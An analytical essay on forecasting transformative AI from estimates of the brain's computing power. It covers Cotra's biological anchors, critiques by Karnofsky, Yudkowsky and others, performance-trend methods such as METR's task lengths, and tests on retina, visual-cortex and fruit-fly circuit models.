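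The neural-network anchors largely determine the median date, whatever happens to the evolution anchor. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median falls roughly within the medium-horizon estimates. But Cotra's distribution already includes some chance that the brain is more powerful than her central estimate. She lists this among the ways that training could need more compute than the long-horizon anchor suggests. A forecaster who hears an argument for, say, 1e17 FLOP/s should therefore give more weight to one part of the existing distribution, rather than shift the whole distribution to match a brain estimate two orders of magnitude higher.

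### Forecasts based on running cost

A higher brain estimate can also imply later AI because the AI would be too expensive to use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was written for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies.

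In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely," Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the 1e15 that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient. They think AI could need more or less than the brain, and give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. That range begins at about 1e16, so Carlsmith's figure falls in the lower tail. They also judge that computers are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expect at most about two orders of improvement within 15 years. Based on these estimates, they give a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour by 2043, if the necessary algorithms exist.

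This step depends heavily on the brain estimate. Cotra estimates, somewhat optimistically, that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, $25 an hour pays for about 7e14 FLOP/s, which is nearly enough to match Carlsmith's brain estimate but five or six orders of magnitude short of the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. If Carlsmith's estimate is the requirement, the hardware was almost cheap enough before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast began.

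Their final probability is much less sensitive to the brain estimate. They multiply ten probabilities, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war, and get 0.4%. If low running costs were certain, the result would be 2.5%. A low computing requirement would also make it easier to manufacture enough chips, a step they put at 46%, but even if that step were certain too, the result would rise only to about 5%. The contest's judges had given probabilities from about 10% to 45%. So the high brain estimate accounts for a large part of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' lowest figure, but the other eight steps together lower the forecast more.

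### Gradual automation

Cotra's model has a single threshold, and nothing transformative happens until somebody can afford to cross it. Karnofsky notes that less capable AI might earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to bring the threshold closer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that draws on the work of Moravec and Cotra, includes the financial part of this feedback. More compute lets AI perform a larger share of the economy's tasks, the economy grows, and some of the extra output pays for more compute and research. Users choose their own assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires, so the model produces scenarios instead of one date.

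*GATE* treats training compute and running compute as separate inputs. Training compute helps determine which tasks AI can do, and running compute helps determine how many "digital workers" are available to do them. If each worker needs as much compute as a brain, 1e21 FLOP/s of hardware supports a million workers under Carlsmith's brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, but only one under an estimate of 1e21.

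In a model of this kind, a higher requirement could therefore delay AI by more than the extra compute alone would suggest. If every stage of automation takes more compute, the early stages come later, and so does the income from them that would help pay for the later stages. The delay would be shorter if the higher brain estimate applied only to the hardest tasks, because companies could automate the easier ones on the original schedule and spend the proceeds on compute for the harder ones.

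## The view that the brain gives an upper bound and no date

In Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives when developers can afford the compute she estimates it needs, so a higher brain estimate usually means a later date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, instead treats her estimates as amounts of compute that would probably be enough. The date when developers can afford that much compute is then a rough latest date for transformative AI, since somebody may find a cheaper way to build it before then.

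### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's model. Its main forecasts assume that developers will train one enormous system by trial and error on long tasks, which he thinks unlikely. He expects companies to start with narrow systems, earn money from them and learn from how people use them, until some combination of systems can automate much of science. The model also leaves out the difficulty of getting suitable training data, and the chance of a breakthrough that makes most of the compute unnecessary. A climate model, by contrast, is meant to include every major influence on temperature, so its output can serve as a best guess.

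Despite these gaps, Karnofsky thinks the model limits which forecasts are reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough compute might be affordable, but several other uncertain things would have to go right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Developers could afford huge training runs for models ten times the size of a brain |
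| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | Developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done |

These are judgements rather than outputs of the model. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most topics he would translate that into a 60% to 65% probability that it arrives by then. He lowers the probability to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof.

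The brain's existence can support only the lower ends of these ranges. If some amount of compute is enough, and developers will be able to afford it by 2060, then a 5% chance by 2060 looks too low. But that argument gives no reason to think a 90% chance by 2036 is too high. Karnofsky accepts this in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which answers a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that the anchors give people no reason to change their minds if they expect AI soon on grounds unrelated to biology. He argues against early dates mostly because he has seen no strong argument for them.

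Cotra also expects that routes that need less compute may come first, which on its own would make her probabilities too low. But she thinks the model's probabilities are too high for its first few years, when a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval could hold AI back even if there were enough compute. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she settles on treating the output as "a rough central estimate". She therefore draws a date from the model, and the view that the brain gives only an upper bound is more cautious than hers.

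### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The argument for a latest date has three premises:

1. A machine with a known amount of running compute could do what a brain does, given the right software.
2. Developers will be able to afford the training compute needed to find that software.
3. They will be able to supply the data or environments that the training requires.

The premise about running compute is the safest. Brains exist, so some amount of compute is enough to match them, unless they do something that no ordinary computer can imitate. The brain doesn't show how little compute would be enough, as Carlsmith's bridge analogy illustrates, but an upper bound requires only that the brain estimate isn't too low.

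The brain estimate alone doesn't support the premise about training compute. In 2020, enough processors to match Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s cost about $100,000, yet nobody had the software for a humanlike AI. A forecaster who knows only the compute needed to run such an AI can work out when the hardware will be adequate, but can't set a latest date for the AI's arrival.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a brain performs 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP while growing up, based on 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s over a billion seconds. The post assumes that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI labs are not much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. In 2020, 1e24 FLOP cost only about $10 million, and Google's language model PaLM used roughly twice that much computation without becoming able to do everything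 an adult can. So the computation of growing up was not an upper bound for the methods of the time. One likely reason is that a baby starts with a brain whose design has already evolved, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to evolve it. The post gives separate, much larger figures for evolution.

Yudkowsky doubts that more compute would be enough with existing methods. He expected a GPT-style model, scaled up to the size Cotra calculates for a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thinks methods fairly close to GPT's would probably work, given decades of further innovation. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* sides with Cotra on most such disputes and credits her with being right about scaling. That helps Karnofsky's case, but later models also benefited from new training methods, so their success doesn't show that the methods of 2020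 would have been enough.

The premise about data can fail even if compute is unlimited. An AI that learns by trial and error needs a huge number of tries at the task, and Karnofsky grants that arranging this for something like scientific research may be prohibitively difficult. He replies that once compute is plentiful, companies will have strong incentives and several decades to remove the remaining obstacles. That seems reasonable for 2100 and less so for 2036. Because the argument is about what companies will do, estimates of the brain's computing power don't affect its strength.

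### Evolution as the most generous ceiling

Evolution found the human brain without a designer, so a count of all the computation evolution used should include the search for the brain's design as well as the running of it. If developers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection, that total is enough to develop human-level AI.

Cotra's evolution anchor of 1e41 FLOP is an estimate of the total computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over about 600 million years, or 1e16 seconds. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode and uses 1e21 as the number alive at once. Estimates of the nematode population range from 1e20 to 1e22, and the best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses.

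Today's seven billion people, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25. But the worms dominate the total because there were no people for almost all of those 600 million years, while tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now.

The ceiling is far above the amount of computation developers have used so far. AlphaStar's training used as much computation as the worms perform in a hundredth of a second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) makes a similar comparison with GPT-4, whose estimated 2e25 FLOP is about two seconds' worth. Both systems can do things that no worm can, which suggests that engineers get much more out of each FLOP than evolution did. Cotra gives some reasons why evolution was wasteful. The number of animals depended on how many a habitat could support, which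 may have been far more than the search needed, and survival is a noisy measure of ability. Even so, she could understand someone giving a 25% chance, though not a 50% chance, that the requirement is higher than this anchor suggests.

Humans may also owe their existence to luck. Any species that wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, so its own existence is poor evidence that a second attempt would succeed. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Ege Erdil estimates that correcting for this could raise the ceiling by up to six orders of magnitude, to 1e47. But Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In the model he uses, the last very improbable step toward humans would have happened about 300 million years ago. The abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, so they were probably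 not one of the improbable steps.

### Energy budgets and simulated worlds

Erdil also estimated evolution's computation from the energy available to it, which avoids counting animals. The Earth's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year. At the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin, that is enough energy to erase 1e47 bits. Erdil then lowers this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is warmer than 3 kelvin, each FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution. This leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

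Ahuja and Schmidt used a person's computing efficiency instead of the Landauer limit. They reasoned that this still gives an upper bound, because the human brain and body do more computation per joule than the average process on Earth. They got about 6e40 FLOP from the brain's energy use and 2e40 from all the food a person eats, both below Cotra's 1e41.

The brain's efficiency can't account for most of that reduction. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. Dividing a billion years of the Earth's energy, 4e33 joules, by that amount gives 2e47 FLOP. Even if only a thousandth of the energy counts, the result is 2e44, close to Erdil's figure. Reaching 6e40 takes a further cut of more than three orders of magnitude, which must come from other assumptions in their spreadsheet. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence for a lower ceiling.

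A more basic objection is that repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating an environment as well as the nervous systems in it. Nuño Sempere, whose criticism Ahuja and Schmidt set out to extend, suggested two comparisons. The game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine with a peak of 4e13 FLOP/s. Running them for 1e16 seconds would take 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP respectively, a negligible addition to 1e41 FLOP.

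But that pays for one copy of Minecraft, shared by 1e21 worms. If every worm needed surroundings that took as much computation as the whole game, the total would be 5e48 FLOP. At the extreme, a blogger called meanderingmoose proposed simulating every relevant atom:

1e10 people × 1e28 atoms × 1e6 for other life and the environment × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

This allows one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is much too low. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating a brain's molecules come to 1e18 FLOP per molecule per second.

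The right amount of detail for a simulation of evolution is as hard to settle as it is for the brain. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, then gave up. They realised that any answer would be a guess about what evolution could have managed with, whereas the anchor was meant to measure what evolution actually used. Erdil's energy budget doesn't settle it either, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

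Cotra expects environments to need much less computation than the AI that learns in them. That is clearly true for text, so the objection is weak against AI that learns mostly by reading. However, we only know that evolution produced intelligence in a world like ours. A forecaster who replaces that world with text or a simple game gets a much lower upper bound, but can no longer cite a case in which the method worked.

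### What a revised brain estimate does to a ceiling

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power moves the latest date for AI further away but leaves every earlier date as possible as before. With a lower estimate, the latest date moves closer and some late dates become harder to defend.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* illustrates this clearly because each of its figures is a multiple of one human lifetime's computation. For the evolution of our species, the post assumes about 100,000 generations of a million people each and estimates 1e35 to 1e39 FLOP. In one scenario, spending on the largest training run levels off at $100 billion, and the computation that a given share of the economy can buy grows 35% a year from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. A run of 1e39 FLOP then becomes affordable in about 2104. Raising the brain estimate a millionfold moves that date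 to about 2150, and lowering it a hundredfold moves it to about 2089. We can't infer from these dates whether somebody will find a method in the 2030s that needs much less computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt's method also makes the ceiling proportional to the brain estimate, because a brain that does ten times as much computing on 20 watts does ten times as much per joule. Cotra's worm-based total does not have to change when the brain estimate does.

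If learning that the brain estimate is low would make a forecaster more confident of AI by 2050, learning that it is high must make the same forecaster somewhat less confident, even though the estimate is only an upper bound. How far the probability should fall depends on how much of it rested on that bound. The drop should be large for someone who expected AI by 2050 only because the computation a brain does in a lifetime would be affordable, but it may be small for someone whose forecast was based on what AI systems can already do.

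## The view that brain estimates do not constrain forecasts

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should ignore the brain's computing power, even if neuroscientists could measure it exactly. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imaginary conversations with Moravec, with someone who has added up evolution's computation, and with Open Philanthropy. He accepts that AI with human abilities will come eventually, because brains exist and people keep working on the problem. But he sees no valid way to infer the year it will arrive from a number of operations.

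### Two lines that cross at an unknown date

According to Yudkowsky, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the supply of computing power, but they have no good measure of knowledge and know almost nothing about how quickly the requirement falls as knowledge grows. Supply is rising and the requirement is falling, so the two must meet at some point, but nobody can graph the requirement to find out when.

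He suggests that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker route to AI than a vast evolutionary contest between programs, which would have taken about 1e43 operations. By 2021 they had gradient descent, which he thinks had brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to the computation of a single brain, even though the brain itself had not changed.

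Researchers must also know how to use extra computing power for it to help. A winning entry in the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. Its designers had no standard way to get better predictions by putting all that computation into one larger model, so hardware as powerful as the brain would have helped them little.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument draws an analogy between computation and energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible than comparing their energy use only because people know less about the details.

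A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take no more than about 100 steps in a row in a moment of perception, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row each second. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one without extra operations, but a parallel machine cannot always do the same for a serial one, so some tasks that take a brain a great many operations may take a chip very few. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses.

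He adds that the brain's computing is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and that its software for general intelligence evolved much more recently than its neurons and is unlikely to be near the optimum. The energy figure is weak support for his view because it measures joules per operation, and a forecaster needs to know how many operations a task takes.

The brain estimate can still be relevant to forecasts when it is uncertain how AI compares with the brain. Suppose AI needs between a thousandth of the brain's compute and a thousand times as much. If the brain estimate rises a millionfold and those ratios stay the same, both ends of the requirement also rise a millionfold. The dispute is therefore about whether the requirement is correlated with the brain estimate. Yudkowsky needs to claim more than uncertainty, namely that the two are nearly independent,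 and he does: "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

### Moravec's dates

The essay's main example of failure is Moravec, whom Yudkowsky portrays as predicting human-level AI for about 2010. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 1e13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. In 2004 he wrote that several already had, and that Virginia Tech had built one of them from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. (Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.) No AI system of 2010 came close to human ability, so matching the brain's estimated computing power was clearly not enough to produce human-level AI.

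But the 2010 date was for supercomputer hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) writes that in his 1988 book he had predicted humanlike performance on personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. His first forecast, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), was much bolder. He concluded there that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains within ten years.

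| Forecast made | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine expected to match a person | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1e12 | Linked microprocessors costing a few billion dollars | About 1988 |
| Around 1980 | 1e12 | Computer costing several million dollars | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 1e13 | $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 1e14 | $1,000 computer | About 2038 |

Over those twenty years the brain estimate rose a hundredfold, while the price of the machine fell more than a millionfold. So the dates moved later mainly because Moravec changed his mind about how much anyone would spend. In his 1998 paper, Moravec explains that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, even as computers in general improved enormously. Two forecasters who agree about the brain can evidently still give dates decades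 apart, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

In 1998 Moravec also predicted small home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. Only the first prediction proved right. He suspected at the time that his near-term dates were too early and his long-term dates too late. His dates for humanlike AI, 2028 and 2038, have yet to pass.

Karnofsky thinks the record is good. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he takes Moravec's 1988 prediction to be 2010 to 2020 and calls even that impressive, because Moravec was forecasting a technology that was decades away and had no roadmap. Most people at the time assumed nothing of the kind was close. Karnofsky infers that Yudkowsky expects AI to arrive between 2025 and 2040. If it does, Karnofsky thinks Moravec's success should make people somewhat more confident in Moravec's reasoning.

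Yudkowsky criticises Cotra's report by citing Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that AI forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely, and that "a few decades" has been a sensible answer for the past few decades. His reply is a fair defence of the forecasts but a poor one of the method, because if "a few decades" was a good answer however a forecaster reached it, Moravec's record can't show that estimating the brain's computing power helped.

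### Replies to Yudkowsky

Cotra anticipated part of the objection in her report. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she treats each anchor as a level of technical difficulty at which many unknown routes to AI might exist, including some unrelated to modern machine learning. The large model she describes is only an illustration. If that is right, Yudkowsky can't refute the forecast just by showing that developers will build something else.

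The harder part of his objection is that the difficulty itself depends on what people know. Cotra allows for this by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky checks that assumption against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a team with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. To play Go at a professional level with 2006 methods, 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute should have been enough. He does not believe this, because the networks of 2006 stopped working if they had more than a few layers.

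Commenters on the essay discussed chess experiments that show why both sides can find support in history. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But no realistic amount of compute would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. A steady rate of improvement can therefore describe how much less compute an old achievement now takes, and still be a poor guide to what old methods could achieve with more hardware. Cotra's forecast depends on what existing methods could achieve with more hardware, since it estimates how much compute would make the methods of 2020 transformative.

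Karnofsky answers the argument about watts by listing what would make him take an energy anchor seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as its power use rose, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and succeed at tasks such as vision as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions and power use does not. This is the best reply to the analogy because it offers evidence that computation and AI capability are correlated, instead of arguing about whether they could be. The evidence is rough, though, because comparing an AI system with an insect means choosing which of the insect's abilities count. Yudkowsky's imaginary 1988 conversation, for example, includes the complaint that supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

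The blogger Scott Alexander has judged the dispute twice. In his first post, *Biological Anchors*, he noted that Yudkowsky offered few numbers but had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, he compared both positions with five years of progress and found no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected. He found that AI had improved mostly through larger data centres, and that researchers could still express better algorithms as a multiple of physical compute. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation before answering, but Alexander doesn't think that overturned the paradigm.

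Alexander nevertheless thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better long before 2050, and Alexander concludes that the first happened. Most of Cotra's error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, and had little to do with the brain.

Whether the lack of a paradigm shift counts against Yudkowsky depends on how large a change his argument needed. He says in the essay that even a small advance within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it cut computing costs faster than she assumed. His example is mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time. He didn't expect it to succeed, but it has since become common in large language models. His argument about knowledge would lead one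 to expect the faster algorithmic progress that occurred, but not its smoothness. Because progress was smooth, a forecaster with a better growth rate could have used Cotra's framework successfully.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her model's results in 2020, which included about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, were close to her overall beliefs at the time, and that other ways of thinking about the question had not moved her far from them. The brain estimate therefore did constrain her forecast in practice, and her forecast shared the model's mistake about algorithms.

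### Nostalgebraist's objection

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the result of Cotra's model comes mostly from assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. With enough growth, developers can eventually afford the computation required by almost any of the model's anchors, even a repeat of evolution.

Cotra's 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100 assumes that the price of computation eventually falls by a factor of about nine million. If it falls by a factor of only about 900, her model gives 52%. If it never falls, the model gives 34%, because her other trends continue.

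These figures show that the hardware assumption matters, but not that the anchors have no effect on the forecast. Each tenfold fall in price adds about six percentage points, roughly what one would expect if the training requirement could lie anywhere across 20 orders of magnitude. The model only compares how much computation developers can afford with how much they need. A forecaster therefore needs both quantities to get a date, and a tenfold rise in the training requirement has about the same effect as computation staying ten times as expensive.

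*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a narrower version of the complaint. It argues that her hardware forecast is too optimistic because it requires prices to keep halving about every 2.5 years for half a century. If prices fell more slowly, her AI timeline would be later and more uncertain, and readers who already followed the subject would learn little from it.

Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is useful once people grant it. He also thinks AI is on course to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. The objection is therefore strongest for dates late in the century, after small differences in growth have compounded for decades. Nostalgebraist made a stronger point when he briefly warned readers not to put much trust in Cotra's forecast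 of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on one paper about image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

### Forecasts from measured performance

A forecaster can work without a brain estimate by measuring what AI systems do and extending the trend. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then works out how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to half. In its first analysis, in 2025, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, according to Alexander, it was close to a full day for the best systems.

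Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which lets forecasters compare models tested on different benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses METR's task lengths as an input to its AI Futures model. The model estimates when AI could take over the coding at an AI company and how much automated research would then speed up progress.

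| Method | What forecasters extrapolate | Endpoint they have to choose | Does a brain estimate return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task lengths | Length of task that AI completes half the time | Length at which AI could do a whole job or project | No, the comparison with people is in working hours |
| Epoch's index | Combined benchmark score | Score that counts as transformative | Only if they convert the score into compute and take the target from the brain |
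| AI Futures model | Task lengths, then the pace of AI research | Length at which AI can take over coding, and how good it must be at research | No, the targets are human skills |

The endpoint is the weak part of all three. Suppose that AI can handle an eight-hour task and that this length doubles every seven months. Reaching a working month of 170 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or about two and a half years. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings, or a little over four and a half years. If the length doubles every four months instead, reaching a working month takes about a year and a half, and reaching a working year takes a little over two and a half years.

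Alexander doubts that AI would need to handle tasks as long as a year, because people who change jobs more often than that still complete valuable projects together. He reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously accelerating its own development. He also warns that METR's figures may not translate neatly into real work, because a task with clear instructions and an automatic score is easier to hand over than a month of an employee's work.

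He also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's anchor for horizons of seconds, since AI can already do much longer tasks without being transformative. This conflates two quantities. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon length concerns feedback during training, and a model trained with feedback over short horizons might still do long tasks.

Epoch's index has no natural endpoint of this kind, because its scores have no meaning outside the scale. A forecaster has to decide which score would correspond to, say, replacing most office workers. One way is to estimate how scores rise with training compute and how much of that compute a system as capable as a person would need. If the second estimate uses a biological anchor, the forecast again depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

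A brain estimate can also influence a forecast that seems to rest on judgement alone. Some people keep Cotra's framework but replace her anchors with a direct guess, such as that 1e35 FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. That is about 1e11 times the computation she assigns to one human lifetime. Someone who finds the guess generous partly because of that comparison is still relying on a brain estimate.

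Yudkowsky says that anyone with a model good enough to time AI should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. Performance trends yield such predictions, and each new AI system tests them. But the trends don't show whether progress will continue until AI matches the hardest human abilities. A forecaster who thinks it may stall because those abilities require far more compute still has a reason to care how much the brain uses.

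## How much biological detail working circuits need

An estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain works out to 10,000 FLOP/s for each of its 1e11 neurons, while an estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s works out to 10 billion. Researchers can therefore test the two estimates on circuits far smaller than a brain. They pick a circuit whose function they know, build a copy from model neurons that need little computation, and check whether the copy performs the same function.

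### Two ways to cost a retina

Moravec's figure for the retina, 1e9 calculations per second, covers only detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith compares it with two deep networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on salamander cells responding to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, and most of that work is shared between cells. If one network served 2,500 cells, each cell would need about 1e7 FLOP/s. In 2017 Batty and colleagues used a recurrent network on primate cells. It uses about 1e5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell if each cell needs its own network.

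| Method | Per ganglion cell, per second | Whole retina | Whole brain, scaled by volume as Moravec did | Whole brain, other ways of scaling included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's task budget | 1e3 | 1e9 | 1e14 | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Convolutional network | 1e7 | 1e13 | 1e18 | 1e16 to 1e19 |
| Recurrent network | 1e8 | 1e14 | 1e19 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

Part of the gap exists because the retina does more than Moravec accounted for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Predicting exact spikes may also take more computation than detecting edges and motion. But Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out added four or five orders of magnitude.

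The size of the networks probably explains more of it, since nobody had looked for the smallest one that works. The convolutional network uses 2e10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a network that labels photographs, can process ten colour images a second with about 1e10 FLOP/s, each with sixty times as many input values. The estimate also depends on how many cells are assumed to share a network. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells, and if one network served only that many, the retina would need about 2e15 FLOP/s instead of 1e13. Researchers who looked for a smaller imitation of the rat neuron modelled by Beniaguev and colleagues cut the compute by a factor of nearly 2,000. A similar reduction here would bring both whole-brain figures below 1e16.

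The networks could also be too small. Their training covered a narrow range of images, and they don't adapt to changing light. The rest of the brain is probably more plastic than the retina, and it has denser connections and more feedback. Moravec thought that scaling up from the retina might instead overestimate the brain's computation, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Carlsmith treats the network figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 1e17 FLOP/s.

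### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The same reasoning can start from networks that label photographs, if they do part of the visual cortex's work:

whole-brain FLOP/s = classifier's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

EfficientNet-B2 labels photographs using 1e10 FLOP/s. At that rate, labelling would occupy a hundred-thousandth of a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 860,000 neurons, but less than one neuron of a brain that runs at 1e21. Visual neurons may do many things at once, but even if labelling takes up only a thousandth of what each neuron does, the 1e21 estimate implies that fewer than a thousand neurons do it, which is hard to believe.

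Classifiers resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Carlsmith reports that a network trained only to label images could be used to predict 51.6% of the explainable variance in the spiking of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. The share of total variance is much smaller, because explainable variance excludes activity that changes when the animal sees the same image again. The experimenters recorded from 307 neurons and kept about half, those in which the image accounted for more than 15% of the variance. The image accounted for about 28% of the variance in these neurons on average, so the network predicted about a seventh of their total variance.

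Much of the remaining activity may have little to do with labelling images. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. The area also fills in missing parts of a moving pattern. Its neurons keep learning, while a typical classifier's weights stay fixed. Any estimate of the share of the brain that does the classifier's job is therefore mostly a guess.

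It is also unclear whether the image classifiers of 2020 performed as well as people. They chose among 1,000 categories, while people can recognise 30,000 by one generous estimate. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 40% to 45% on a set of photographs designed to be less predictable, although a later network recovered much of that loss. Carlsmith concludes only that the visual cortex gives weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

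### Fly brains built from simple neurons

Fruit flies allow a stricter test, because researchers have mapped the wiring of the whole brain and can switch chosen cells on and off in living animals.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuit in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. Nearly every neuron is a single compartment whose voltage leaks away over time. The wiring diagram determined which cells connect and how many synapses they share, leaving only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The researchers set these by training the network to judge the direction and speed of movement in film clips, without using any recordings of fly neurons.

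The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more when light brightens and others when it dims. Together, the ten versions predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. They also correctly identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as detecting motion in particular directions. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the model still got the light preferences right but did poorly on direction. When they trained it with the connections between cell types but not those between individual cells, its predictions were poor. The model's accuracy therefore came from the wiring and the task, with very little detail inside each neuron.

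Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled almost the entire fruit fly brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs, which fade with time, and firing at a threshold. The researchers had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They stimulated taste neurons in the model and checked which other cells became active and whether the fly would extend its proboscis to feed. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation that used the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the strengths of the connections.

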